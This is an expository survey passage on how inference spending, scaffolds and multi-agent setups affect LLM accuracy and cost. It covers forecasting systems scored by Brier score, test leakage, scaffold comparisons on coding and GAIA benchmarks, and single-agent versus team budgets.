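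A store of examples is easier to move to another model. Sarukkai and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with Llama-3.3-70B, kept the same teacher runs, and got 93% on ALFWorld but only 44% on AppWorld. However, the examples that raised GPT-4's score on MedQA lowered o1-preview's, so developers should test whether the store still helps after each change of model.

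## Forecasting world events with ensembles or with a trained forecaster

A forecasting system takes a question, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates before June, and returns a probability. One model call is enough, but a developer can also pay for a news search and dozens of calls on every question, or train a model to forecast and go back to one call. No one can check a forecast when it is made, because the event hasn't happened yet, so a system that draws ten forecasts has to combine them instead of picking the best one. Once the outcomes are known, developers can train on those questions. Few developers publish what a forecast costs, so this section uses call counts as a proxy for price.

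### The Brier score and the limit of averaging

Researchers usually grade forecasts by the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Even a perfect forecaster stays above zero. If an event really has a 70% chance, the best possible forecast is 70%, which scores 0.21 on average.

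Squared error penalises outliers heavily, so averaging helps. Forecasts of 60% and 100% for an event that doesn't happen score 0.36 and 1, a mean of 0.68, while their average, 80%, scores 0.64. In general, if single forecasts have a Brier score of B, and C is the average product of the errors (p − o) of two different forecasts, then

Brier score of the average of k forecasts = C + (B − C) / k

Two runs of the same model give half of the possible gain, and ten runs give 90%. More runs cannot bring the score below C, which includes the errors that all the runs share and the uncertainty of the event itself.

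### What search, averaging and fine-tuning added in 2024

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, tested 14 models on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms, all opened after the models' training data ended. The best model, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208 without outside information, while the human crowd on the platforms scored 0.149.

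Halawi and colleagues then built a system around GPT-4. The system writes search queries, partly by breaking the question into sub-questions, and sends them to two news services. GPT-3.5 rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, then summarises the relevant ones. GPT-4 reads the 15 best summaries and forecasts three times with different prompts, a fine-tuned GPT-4 forecasts three more times, and the system averages the six forecasts. If a search returns 50 articles and 15 are relevant, each question takes over 70 calls, nearly all to the cheaper GPT-3.5.

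For fine-tuning data, they generated 73,632 forecasts with written reasoning on older questions. They kept the 13,253 that were more accurate than the crowd's forecast and within 15 percentage points of it, and had the budget to train GPT-4 on 6,000 of those.

The full system scored 0.179. It scored 0.186 without the fine-tuned model and 0.206 with neither the fine-tuned model nor search, which was hardly better than a single plain call. Search improved the score by about 0.020 and fine-tuning by about 0.007. Averaging six forecasts improved it by only 0.003, on a separate set of validation questions. A version that relied on a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 0.183, so with the same articles a weaker trained model did about as well as untuned GPT-4.

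Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, used extra calls to query a variety of models, asking 12 models each question three times and taking the median of the 36 answers. On 31 questions from a tournament with 925 human forecasters, the median scored 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19, where lower is better. GPT-4's three answers scored 0.15, so the 33 additional calls made the forecast worse. With only 31 questions, GPT-4's lead over most of the other models could be luck.

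The models also tended to overestimate how likely events were. Their average forecast was 57%, but only 45% of the events happened, and averaging can't remove a bias that most of the models share. Human forecasts had different errors, and when Schoenegger and colleagues averaged GPT-4's forecast with the human median in a second experiment, its score improved from 0.17 to 0.13.

### Ten agents and a supervisor

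*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the investment firm Bridgewater built on OpenAI's o3. Ten agents research each question separately, choosing their own searches. A supervisor agent then reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs more searches to settle them. It overrides the plain average of their forecasts only when it is highly confident. Each question therefore takes 11 agent runs, and each run takes several model calls.

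Alur and colleagues tested it on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that keeps adding questions. The system scored 0.1076, against 0.1221 for o3 on its own. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.1110, too close to the system's score to say which is better.

Extra runs accounted for a small part of the gain. One agent scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140. By the formula above, an unlimited number of runs would reach about 0.1135.

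A correction that needs no model calls did more. Language models tend to hedge toward 50%, an error that all ten runs share. The system pushes the final forecast p away from 50% to a new value p′:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = √3 × log(p / (1 − p))

Multiplying a forecast's log odds by √3 turns 70% into 81%. Applying this to the plain average cut the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Alur and colleagues took the factor from earlier theoretical work rather than fitting it to these questions.

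The supervisor cut the score from 0.1140 to 0.1125, but its benefit probably disappears after the correction, since the complete system and the corrected plain average both score 0.1076. On a second set, 1,610 questions from prediction markets, o3 scored 0.1242 without the supervisor and 0.1258 with it.

The table shows how much each part of the two systems improves the Brier score. The systems were tested on different questions, so only the relative sizes of the improvements are comparable.

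| Part | Halawi and colleagues | Alur and colleagues | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| News search | 0.020 | 0.009 | Dozens of cheap calls, or several per agent |
| Averaging | 0.003 (6 forecasts) | 0.004 (10 runs) | 5 calls, or 9 agent runs |
| A language model that combines the forecasts | Worse than averaging | 0.0015 | 1 call, or 1 agent run |
| Fine-tuning | 0.007 | Not used | None after training |
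| Correction for hedging | No gain | 0.006 | None |

The choice of model made a larger difference than any of the extra runs. On the prediction-market questions, where a lower score is better, the same pipeline without the supervisor scored 0.1485 with GPT-4o, 0.1242 with o3 and 0.1412 with GPT-5, so a newer model was not always better. The market price scored 0.1106, better than the system. A weighted average of the two did better still, at 0.106, because their errors differ.

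### When the answer leaks into the test

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often test on questions about past events and try to hide the outcome. Leakage occurs when the model learns the outcome anyway. It may have read about the event in training, or a search tool may return a page updated afterwards. Alur and colleagues asked one search service for a company's share price with a cut-off of July 21, 2024, and it returned the price from July 2025, taken from a live display on the page.

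They used a language model to flag leaks and checked 502 of its labels by hand. It caught 16 of the 25 real leaks and also flagged 65 clean responses. They estimated that about 1.65% of search results contain leaks. The score barely changed when they removed every flagged response (0.1161 against 0.1159) or replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags (0.1166).

More searches also create more chances for a leak. If 1.65% of results leak and leaks are independent, a system that runs 50 searches on a question would encounter at least one leak more than half the time. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, but a test on past events can still favour the system that searches most.

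Leakage can also make one model look much better than another. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076 on the prediction-market questions, better than any other model and the market price. Alur and colleagues discarded the result after finding that 17% of the model's news queries had leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions.

Asking about events that haven't happened yet avoids the problem. Over a week in August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the system on open markets, and 64 of those had closed by August 26. The system scored 0.1002 on these with search. Without search it scored 0.3609, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The market price scored 0.1111, but 64 questions are too few to tell whether the system is better than the market.

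### Training on resolved questions

Halawi and colleagues had to select good forecasts by comparing them with a crowd's forecasts. With reinforcement learning, the developer can use the Brier score as the reward. The model then needs to make only one forecast per question at deployment.

In practice, the Brier score works less well alone as a training reward. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on about 50,000 open-ended questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. When the model gave a low-confidence answer to a hard open-ended question, being right hardly changed its Brier score, so training did little to encourage it to keep looking for the right answer. Adding a reward for correct answers improved accuracy without harming the Brier score on the validation questions. The model then answered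 "Unknown" only about 4% of the time.

*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids leakage by training on live questions. An agent searches the web and makes a forecast, and once the outcome is known, it receives the negative Brier score as its reward. Training ran for eight consecutive days, and the researchers tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. *AlphaBet* (2026) has an agent forecast the same question on several dates, optionally keeping a notebook between them, and rewards it for the accuracy of the whole series.

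In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) describe a trained 14-billion-parameter model that matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and had better-calibrated probabilities. They consider this suggestive but not conclusive, and call for comparisons that give each method the same data, model and compute. Such comparisons are needed to estimate how many averaged calls the training replaces.

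If RL samples eight forecasts for each of 52,000 questions, one pass takes 416,000 forecasts. If one run of the trained model then matches an average of ten runs of the untrained one, it saves nine runs per question, and it would have to answer roughly 46,000 questions to make up for the training forecasts alone. A Metaculus bot tournament has about 300 questions and takes place three times a year, so better accuracy, rather than fewer runs, would have to justify the training.

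### ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments

ForecastBench scores systems only on events that were still in the future when they made their forecasts. Some questions come from prediction markets and others from databases, such as those of economic statistics. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* ranked GPT-4.5 first among the models with 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. GPT-4.5 is a very large model that doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the 0.0145 that Alur and colleagues' system gained over plain o3 equals roughly a year of progress at that rate.

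By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best, from Cassi AI, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them into a final forecast. Three systems from the company Torchcast, which combine its own trained models with commercial ones, led a preliminary ranking on database questions. The institute last surveyed superforecasters in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

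On market questions, the systems also receive the current market price, and a system that repeats it can do well. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous author, counted 442 systems in *The Copier Line* that scored worse than the price they were given. None of the 527 systems on the benchmark beat it after a correction for the number of systems tested. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that the searches and extra calls helped.

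Metaculus runs tournaments in which its own bots use different models with the same prompt. A typical bot searches for news once, forecasts five times and submits an aggregate. Outside developers enter bots of their own design.

In spring 2026, Metaculus compared 65 of its bots on peer score, which measures accuracy relative to the other participants. GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3 and the much older o3 came fourth with 8.5, but their margins of error overlap. With longer reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 instead of 6.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.9 instead of 6.2, but these differences are also within the margins of error. Eleven other bots all used DeepSeek-R1 with different search set-ups, and Metaculus found no difference between them beyond noise.

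Custom systems did better than the standard one. A Metaculus bot using o1 won the tournament in early 2025 and one using o3 came second in the next, but no Metaculus bot reached the top ten in spring 2026. The winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several research tools in parallel and combines several forecasts. The entries differed in models as well as design, and with 111 outside bots competing, some of the lead at the top is probably luck.

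Combining a few different bots improved accuracy, but adding many more reduced it. Against a team of ten professional forecasters, the best single bot scored −4.5 points per question, where zero means equal accuracy. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In the summer tournament, the top ten bots together scored −0.26 and all 274 scored −12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Additional bots improve an average only if they are accurate enough or make different mistakes, which was evidently not true of most of the 274.

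Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that plain models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. A developer who builds such a system therefore gets a temporary lead, as with a fine-tuned model. Extra calls are still cheap for a single important question. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, while 100 model calls at ten cents each cost $10.

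## The same model in different scaffolds

The Metaculus tournaments can't show how much of a bot's score comes from its model and how much from the software around it, or scaffold, because the entries differed in both. Researchers can separate the two by running one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Designing and testing a scaffold is a one-time cost, but its prompts, tools and retries also affect how many tokens the model uses on every task.

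### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted a common unit for the improvements that developers make after pre-training, such as scaffolds, fine-tuning and better prompts. Ten more points on a mathematics test and ten more on a coding test may be very different gains, so they converted both into training compute:

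1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance p* of the same model with the improvement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without it.
4. Divide one by the other: compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that, on that benchmark, the improvement is worth five times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues took scores from other papers and ran no experiments of their own. Those papers seldom give enough data to estimate C′, so most of the figures are lower limits. If a small model with the improvement beats a larger one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of their training compute. For example, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a verifier choosing among 100 answers beat the 175-billion version on grade-school word problems. The larger model took 26 times the training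 compute, so the gain was above 26, but the improvement used about 200 times the inference compute.

Davidson and colleagues' main estimate for an agent scaffold concerns LATS, which searches a tree of possible actions, such as testing a program it has written. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. They put GPT-4's training compute at ten times GPT-3.5's, so LATS improved GPT-3.5 by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. LATS samples five actions at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice per action, for up to 80 calls instead of one. This is a worse rate than usual, since 10 to 30 times more inference usually replaces a tenfold increase in training compute. But the comparison assumes that every search runs to full depth, and each GPT-3.5 token probably took less compute than a GPT-4 token.

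The estimated gain on HotPotQA, equivalent to about 400 times the compute, is much less reliable because it comes from a line through only two points, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With ordinary prompts, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5. LATS scored 39 points higher than ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. If every 15 points requires ten times the compute, 39 points requires 10^(39/15), or about 400 times.

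The measure is undefined for most agents. A model without tools can't browse a website however much compute went into training it, so C′ doesn't exist. A very high gain can also mean only that extra training does little for that benchmark. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agent scaffolds with one another instead.

Several researchers compared the same model in different scaffolds in 2026, with results that look contradictory. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, estimated that a better scaffold can make the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper to reach. Vats and Golev, in the ICML workshop paper *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, measured a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task between scaffolds whose pass rates differed by at most 8 points. Starace, in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found accuracy gaps of up to 28 points. In February, METR found no clear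 advantage for the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models.

### Effects on cost

Gundlach and colleagues used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agents' scores and costs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, began it with 21,730 runs over nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. On several benchmarks, the same model runs both in a specialist scaffold written for that benchmark and in one generalist scaffold, where it acts only by writing Python code.

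By the time of the analysis, the leaderboard covered 18 models. Gundlach and colleagues plotted the best accuracy each scaffold achieved at each price. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, the same accuracy can cost up to 100 times more with one scaffold than with another. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so the best switches of scaffold cut the price by as much as roughly two years of progress.

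A developer who keeps the same model shouldn't expect a hundredfold saving. Each curve joins the best models for one scaffold, so the two curves may reach the same accuracy with a cheap model on one and an expensive model on the other. Kapoor and colleagues compared the scaffolds using the same models on CORE-Bench Hard and a small set of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The specialist scaffold was more accurate in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the generalist was cheaper in 20 of 24. Most of the hundredfold saving therefore probably comes from a specialist scaffold raising a cheap model to the accuracy of an expensive one.

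Gundlach and colleagues also used a regression to see whether models or scaffolds matter more:

log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = a × log(price) + benchmark effect + model effect or scaffold effect

Price and benchmark alone explain about half of the variation (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the model improves the fit, but adding the scaffold instead improves it more. These results depend heavily on which models and scaffolds are in the data. The eighteen frontier models differ less than a mix of strong and weak models would, so the model effect has less variation to explain. Nearly every scaffold is compared against the same generalist scaffold, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that a baseline without tools would have made the other scaffolds look far better.

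Many of the specialist scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark and may be overfitted to it. In one extreme case, Kapoor and colleagues excluded a scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer-service test, after finding real benchmark questions among its worked examples.

The 40-fold figure has a different weakness. Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. The last column of the table shows total tokens divided by the number of runs and by the average number of turns.

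| Scaffold and model | Pass rate | Tokens per solved task | Average turns | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 28,142 | 18 | about 750 |
| OpenHands, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50% | 841,201 | 26 | about 16,200 |
| OpenCode, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50% | 1,147,740 | 22 | about 26,400 |
| Goose, MiniMax M2.5 | 38% | 36,950 | 25 | about 560 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.5 | 46% | 843,286 | 24 | about 16,000 |
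| OpenCode, MiniMax M2.5 | 46% | 1,546,977 | 27 | about 25,900 |

A count of 750 tokens a turn is implausibly low for an agent that resends its instructions and history every turn. The fixed prompt alone takes about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that gives the model only a command line. Goose reports a single total, while the counts for the other two scaffolds add up prompt, output and cached tokens. Goose's total probably leaves out most of the resent text. Vats and Golev mention token accounting as one possible cause of the gap, but consider the 40-fold ratio robust because Goose does report totals. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands is more reliable because their tokens are counted the same way. The ratio between those two is 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

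An error of this kind did change the results of *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026), which ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in their developers' own scaffolds and in a neutral one called deepagents. Some software libraries include cached tokens in their input count and others don't, but the study's code treated them all alike, which overstated the cost of most of the neutral runs by a factor of 5 to 8. After the correction, the neutral scaffold cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as the developer's own with Opus, and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. The Opus ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on how the spending is assigned for 58 runs on the Anthropic account that left no usage record.

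*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) has the most careful cost figures. It compares Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and prices every run from its token counts at one list price per model. The table gives the average cost per attempt in the first run, except for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where the average covers two runs.

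| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | ¥1.81 | ¥0.97 | ¥0.56 | 3.2 |
| HY4-Preview | ¥2.86 | ¥4.13 | ¥2.41 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ¥0.98 | ¥1.02 | ¥0.66 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | ¥0.31 | ¥0.35 | ¥0.41 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 | 1.08 |

No scaffold is always the cheapest, because cost depends on the length of the fixed prompt, how much history the scaffold keeps and how many steps the model takes. Claude Code's prompt and tool descriptions come to 16,600 tokens and OpenCode's to 7,000. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent took about the same number of steps, so Claude Code was more expensive because its input per step was larger. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104, and it used the most tokens despite having the shortest prompt. Over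 two runs with GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, a difference that could be due to chance, but each success cost ¥4.28 with Claude Code and ¥1.36 with OpenCode.

### Effects on accuracy

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It normally uses two of its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy before every action, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It then ran Opus in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, and compared the time horizons across many random resamplings of the results. Opus had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither scaffold was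 clearly better. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5% of the samples, so Triframe was probably better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Claude Code may need more tokens than a simple loop, so METR raised its budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens per task. In a preliminary measurement, the time horizon barely changed. The commercial scaffolds may perform worse without a person, since their makers expect one to check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering to do more, even though no user was present. METR tested the ordinary GPT-5, not GPT-5-Codex, which might use the Codex scaffold much better, though METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon.

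Starace's results suggest the opposite. The study ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. One scaffold was plain ReAct, one divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one wrote a plan and then carried it out. On the harder of the two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater and 56% with ReAct, a gap of 28 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds on that level was only 6 points.

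The 28-point gap excludes runs that ended in a fault in Anthropic's service, which mostly affected the two structured scaffolds. When Starace counted those runs as failures, the gap was 14 points. The fault appeared when a tool for fetching web pages returned an unexpected error code, so the excluded questions may well have been harder than average. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

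ReAct also had to operate a web browser, while the other scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The two scaffolds with the same tools helped Opus by nearly the same amount (1.20 and 1.29 in log odds), so the tools, rather than the division of labour, may account for much of the gap. Starace had also turned reasoning off in every model, so a scaffold that makes a model plan first may supply some of the thinking that the model would otherwise do by itself.

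Few of these comparisons measure how much a score varies between repeated runs of the same setup. Liu and Han reran the same model in the same scaffold on the same tasks, and 13% of the 45 hard tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. The share was also 13% when they switched scaffolds, and 26% when they switched models. Averaged over seven models, no scaffold was significantly better than another on those tasks. Four of the models also attempted another 445 tasks, and there Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons.

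By their calculation, a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Vats and Golev used 50 tasks, so the small differences they found, 0 to 8 points, are weak evidence that the scaffolds are equally good. The interval for the largest difference is 0 to 18 points.

Liu and Han also found two large effects of using OpenCode, one negative and one positive. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds on the 445 tasks. Most of this gap probably comes from the limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code reached its limit in 52 attempts and prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode stopped, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks in two runs, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the other 445. *Pairing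 Matters* (2026) likewise found no single best scaffold across 18 combinations of scaffold and model, with gaps of up to 44 points between scaffolds for the same model.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. METR compared Claude Code and Codex with scaffolds that already worked well for each model. In its preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each commercial product with the better of the two scaffolds for its model. Starace notes that METR had earlier spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models. Starace's own baseline was an untuned, standard ReAct agent from a public library, and Gundlach and colleagues used a single general-purpose agent for all tasks. A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can lower scores more than any design choice.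 Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter for the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

The effect of a scaffold also depends on the task. In software repair, a strong model can do almost everything from a command line, so more tools add little. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, the number of hard tasks Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. On GAIA, an agent that can't search the web efficiently misses facts it needs.

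Even within programming, a scaffold can be better for one kind of work and worse for another. Arjmandi found no overall advantage for Anthropic's scaffold over the neutral one (48.8% against 50.0%), but Anthropic's was 9 points behind on repairs to existing software and 23.7 points ahead on contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, and only 19 of the 80 tasks were contest problems, so the difference between the two kinds of work needs a new test.

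Scaffolds differ most when the model's context, the text it can read at once, is small. Liu and Han cite a study in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score when the context held only 20,000 tokens. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent overflowed the context in 11 of 45 hard tasks because it never shortens its history. But the other scaffolds failed most of those tasks too, so the overflow caused few extra failures. In METR's test with 32 million tokens, by contrast, Claude Code already had enough, and more tokens added almost nothing.

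Training can also fit a model to a particular scaffold. Anthropic can use reinforcement learning to train Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that this explains why the two together score very high on CORE-Bench, though they say their data can't confirm it.

The evidence from small models is stronger. Liu and Han cite experiments in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's runs lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the base models varied far less. For frontier models the effect looks small, at least in software repair. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code was ahead by about 2 points, with a plausible range of 0 to 4.

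### What an agent's bill consists of

Scaffolds often change a model's cost more than its score. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in OpenHands on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, four times each. An average task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code and about 3,500 times as many as a single-turn code reasoning problem.

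Nearly all of the difference is input, mostly history that is sent again. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached text was the largest item in tokens and dollars in every phase of the work, from setup to the final summary, despite its low price. It probably makes up a smaller share of the cost on Claude Opus 5.5, where the discount for cached text is larger. The sudden rises in cost within a run came when the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote a long script.

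The cost of running the same agent on the same task can vary widely. Across four runs of the same task, the most expensive cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file, so much of the extra cost came from repeated work.

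Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Agents also use many tokens on tasks they can't do. Bai and colleagues compared 100 tasks that every model failed with 230 that every model solved. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the failed tasks, and GPT-5 less than half a million more. A scaffold that recognised hopeless tasks early could therefore save many tokens with some models but few with others.

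Users can't easily predict how much a task will cost. Bai and colleagues asked each agent to inspect a task and estimate its token use before starting. The estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were systematically too low. Human experts' difficulty ratings also predicted token use only weakly.

### What it costs to build a scaffold

All of these costs are for running a finished scaffold. Davidson and colleagues counted the compute for fine-tuning, usually less than 1% of the cost of pre-training, but left out human labour, and later comparisons mostly do the same. Starace's costs per correct answer exclude the money spent on pilot and debugging runs. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for it.

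A developer also has to pay to find out whether a change helped. Liu and Han calculate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. At $0.40 a task, roughly what Claude Opus 5.5 cost on the hard tasks, one run over all 445 costs up to $178. At that price, testing 20 variants against one baseline run would cost about $3,700. Detecting smaller improvements would take more tasks or more runs.

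The break-even formula also applies to scaffolds, with salaries and tests as the one-off cost F. Suppose an engineer spends three weeks building a scaffold at $4,000 a week, for a total of $12,000. If it saved as much as OpenCode saves over Claude Code with GLM-5.3-Flash, about $0.18 a task at seven yuan to the dollar, it would break even after about 67,000 tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, where the scaffolds differ by $0.03 a task, it would take 400,000. A developer who adopts an existing scaffold avoids most of this cost, and a company that sells one can spread it over all its customers. For a single team, building a scaffold to save tokens seldom pays unless it also lets a cheaper model do the work.

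Maintenance adds to the cost, since popular scaffolds now get more than two new releases a day. Liu and Han cite an experiment with one fixed model in 35 consecutive releases of the same scaffold. The score did not rise significantly, but token use nearly doubled.

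## Several agents against one on the same token budget

A scaffold can also divide a task among several agents, each with its own instructions and context, that read one another's messages. For example, a planner may hand out steps to workers, or several copies of a model may debate an answer. These multi-agent systems, or teams, often beat a single agent, but they also make many more calls. In a fair test, the single agent can use as many tokens as the team, either to think longer or to vote over independent answers, which requires no messages.

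Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies. Five of them compared teams with a single model's answer and with a vote over several of its answers. Teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat the vote. Across all comparisons with a vote or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and failed to come out ahead 74% of the time. Six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, so the failure rate is probably lower in the literature as a whole.

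### What coordination costs

Suppose K agents work for T rounds. Every call starts with a fixed prompt of c tokens, which describes the agent's role and the task. In each round, every agent also rereads all the messages from earlier rounds, which average ℓ tokens each. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the total overhead as

K × T × c + ½ × K² × T × (T − 1) × ℓ

If the whole team may use B tokens, each call has this much left for reasoning and for writing its own message:

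B / (K × T) − c − ½ × K × (T − 1) × ℓ

With a budget of 20,000 tokens, prompts of 500 and messages of 300, a single agent that makes one call has 19,500 tokens left to reason with. Three agents working for two rounds make six calls, use 5,700 tokens on prompts and earlier messages, and have 14,300 left, or about 2,400 per call. Five agents working for three rounds would need 30,000 tokens for prompts and messages alone, which exceeds the budget before any reasoning is counted.

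The benefit of using a team depends on whether its agents have different information. If every agent sees the same prompt, their messages can't contain information about the answer that the prompt lacks. Messages might still help a model make better use of the prompt, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B debate 250 MMLU-Pro exam questions for three rounds. The debate got 56.7% right, against 40.8% for a single answer. But it used 19,571 tokens per question, the same as 22 separate answers, and a vote over 16 answers got 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. When the agents received messages about unrelated questions instead, they still got 55.0%, so most of the gain came from answering repeatedly. With only 250 questions, the test can't rule out that debate is up to 3.5 points better than voting with the same number of tokens.

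Debate can help more when each agent holds evidence that the others lack. In a second test, five agents chose among four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. Six other criteria together favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of these. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time, against 7.7% for a vote among agents with the same partial views. Random guessing would find it 25% of the time, while a single call that saw all the evidence found it 92.5% of the time with 777 tokens. Stronger models may share evidence better, but there is little reason to split evidence that fits in one prompt.

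### Equal thinking budgets on multi-hop questions

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) limited only thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning. Prompts and final answers did not count toward the limit, so the overhead in the formula did not reduce the teams' budget. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks that require connecting several facts. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

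They compared a single agent with five kinds of team. These are the average scores over the eight pairs of model and benchmark, for the single agent and three of the teams:

| Thinking budget | Single agent | Workers in sequence | Specialised roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
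| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

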